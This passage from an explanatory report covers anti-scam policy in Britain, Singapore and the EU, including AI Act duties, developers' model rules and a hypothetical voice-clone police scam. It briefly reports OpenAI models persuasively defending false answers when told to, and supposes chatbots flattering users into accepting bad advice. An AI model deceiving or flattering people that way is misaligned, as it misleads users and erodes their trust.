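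Neither finding settles the question. Banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is difficult to apply even when they think a customer has been careless, so 3% may be too low. More importantly, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. The policy could hardly have changed the behaviour of the other 76%, and people may respond differently once most of them know about refunds.

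The type of scam probably matters. A woman who thinks the police have told her to move her savings to protect them isn't counting on a refund, because she doesn't suspect fraud. Someone who buys cheap concert tickets from a stranger may know she is taking a risk, so carelessness should appear first in purchase scams like this. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value purchase scams. However, Frontier Economics found signs that fraudsters were asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one, which would raise the number of payments even if people were just as careful as before.

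Customers also still have some reasons to be careful. Banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim, which can exceed the price of the tickets. In a British survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects such as distress. Refunds shift losses from victims to banks, so the population becomes less exploitable only if fewer frauds succeed.

### Delaying risky payments

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to reconsider and the bank time to investigate. British banks normally have to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes rules that allow them up to 72 more hours when they suspect fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) explains that the rules do not require banks to use this extra time.

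Since October 2025, large banks in Singapore have held or blocked transfers that would drain large sums from accounts with substantial balances. Customers can also lock part of their savings in advance so that nobody can move it online. By June 2026, about 589,000 people had locked almost S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each. The lock lets people decide how to protect their savings while they are calm instead of during a frightening call.

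Waiting does not help a victim who remains as convinced as June was. Singapore's police can order banks to restrict such a victim's account against her wishes, and they did so 18 times in the law's first year. More often they send warnings. In the first half of 2026 they texted more than 9,180 people they had identified as victims, and they estimate that this prevented S$99.5 million in losses. That estimate depends on how much the victims would otherwise have paid, which nobody can observe.

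### Duties on AI systems and their developers

None of these measures is specific to AI, but the European Union also regulates AI directly. Article 5 of its AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans harmful systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026). Because they apply only where significant harm is likely, they probably don't cover a chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate arguments, or one that flatters a user into accepting slightly bad advice.

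Disclosure duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that companies had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

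These duties mainly affect companies that intend to obey the law. A criminal can choose a tool that adds no mark, and a person on the phone could not hear the mark even if there were one. Telling people they are talking to an AI has also made little difference to how much it persuades them.

Developers also publish their own rules. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The company accepts dependence that users would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to deceive users, flatter them or pursue an agenda of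 their own, and to support users' ties with other people.

Such documents describe how companies want their models to behave, but actual behaviour can differ. For example, OpenAI's models persuasively defended false answers when researchers told them to. Companies can also change these rules themselves, unlike laws.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Singapore's registry of text senders | Binding |
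| Singapore's loss-sharing rules | Guidelines that set expectations for payouts |
| British refunds of up to £85,000 | Binding, with exceptions |
| Extra 72-hour payment delays in Britain | Optional for banks |
| EU ban on certain manipulative AI | Binding since 2 February 2025 |
| EU duty to tell people they face an AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| EU duty to mark synthetic content | Binding since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
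| EU guidelines and code of practice on disclosure | Not binding; the code is voluntary |
| Developers' rules for their own models | Promises |

### A cloned voice from the police

Imagine that a retired teacher in Singapore gets the same kind of call as June. Someone posing as a bank employee transfers her to someone posing as a police officer, who tells her to move her savings. The second caller uses a real officer's name and an AI clone of that officer's voice, made from a television interview. Apart from the cloned voice, this is a familiar fraud. The Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on government officials impersonation scams involving telephone numbers* (2026) describes at least 12 cases since May with the same sequence of callers and losses of about $274,000.

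A policy of protecting trust would do little to help her during the call. It might even make her more cooperative, because she has always thought well of the police. It would benefit other people, such as a real detective who needs witnesses to answer the phone.

O'Neill's approach would give her a reason to refuse that does not depend on how the voice sounds. Singapore's officials never ask people by phone to transfer money, disclose banking logins or move the call to another agency, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lose S$2.9mil in less than three weeks* (2026). If she remembers this, even a perfect imitation fails. She can hang up and ring the national anti-scam helpline on 1799, which takes around 500 calls a day, most from people checking whether something is a scam. But she has to remember the rule while a policeman seems to be threatening her, and trust the helpline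 more than the voice.

Safeguards around her would help even if she believed the caller. The bank's app would show no notification, although she might not think to look. The bank might then hold her transfer, and a lock on her savings would prevent most of the money from being moved online. Suppose call screening stops half of all such calls, half of the people reached remember the rule, and payment checks stop half of the remaining transfers. Then 125 out of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The true number would probably be higher, because a caller who has convinced his victim can coach her to lie to the bank. He might also send someone to collect cash or gold from her home, which Singapore's police increasingly see. Payment checks would miss a handover of gold she already owned.

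If she lost the money, Singapore's loss-sharing rules would not cover her, because she made the transfer herself. In Britain, her bank would normally refund a transfer to another British account, but not a cash payment or a transfer abroad. EU law would require the company behind the voice-cloning tool to mark the audio, but she would not hear the mark in the fake policeman's voice.

### Who pays for suspicion

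Misplaced suspicion harms honest people. More than 1.3 million phone subscribers in Singapore have chosen to block all calls from overseas, including any from relatives and employers abroad. Texts from a small club that has not registered its name are labelled as likely scams. Singapore has also removed most officials' contact details from its public directory, according to ThreatCluster's *Singapore Government Directory Streamlined to Combat Rising Scam Threats*. This gives impostors fewer names to use but makes real officials harder to reach.

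Payment checks also affect some customers more than others. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that Britain's stricter controls have reduced the use of fast payments overall. The extra checks fall mainly on cryptocurrency purchases, payments abroad, suspected criminal accounts and customers who may be vulnerable, so a migrant who supports her parents overseas is more likely to face questions than someone paying a local plumber.

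Banks do not bear much of this cost. Under the draft British rules that Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* describes, a bank owes the customer any interest or charges that result from a delay. At an interest rate of 5%, holding £10,000 for three days costs about £4. Letting a fraud of the same size through costs the sender's bank £5,000, its half of the refund. On those figures alone, the bank gains from holding any payment with more than

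4 / (5,000 + 4) ≈ 0.08%

probability of fraud, or about one in 1,250. For every fraud it stopped at that level of suspicion, it would delay more than 1,200 genuine payments. The law prevents this extreme by requiring reasonable grounds for suspicion, and annoyed customers can change banks. Still, a builder who cannot pay his workers on Friday may lose far more than £4, and unless the delay leads to interest or charges, the bank would not have to compensate him.

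People who need help have even less protection from wrongful suspicion. A traveller who has lost her phone and wallet cannot show a registered name or a verified number when she asks a stranger for the fare home, and her nervousness may make her seem dishonest. Nobody counts the honest requests that people refuse, although police count successful frauds.
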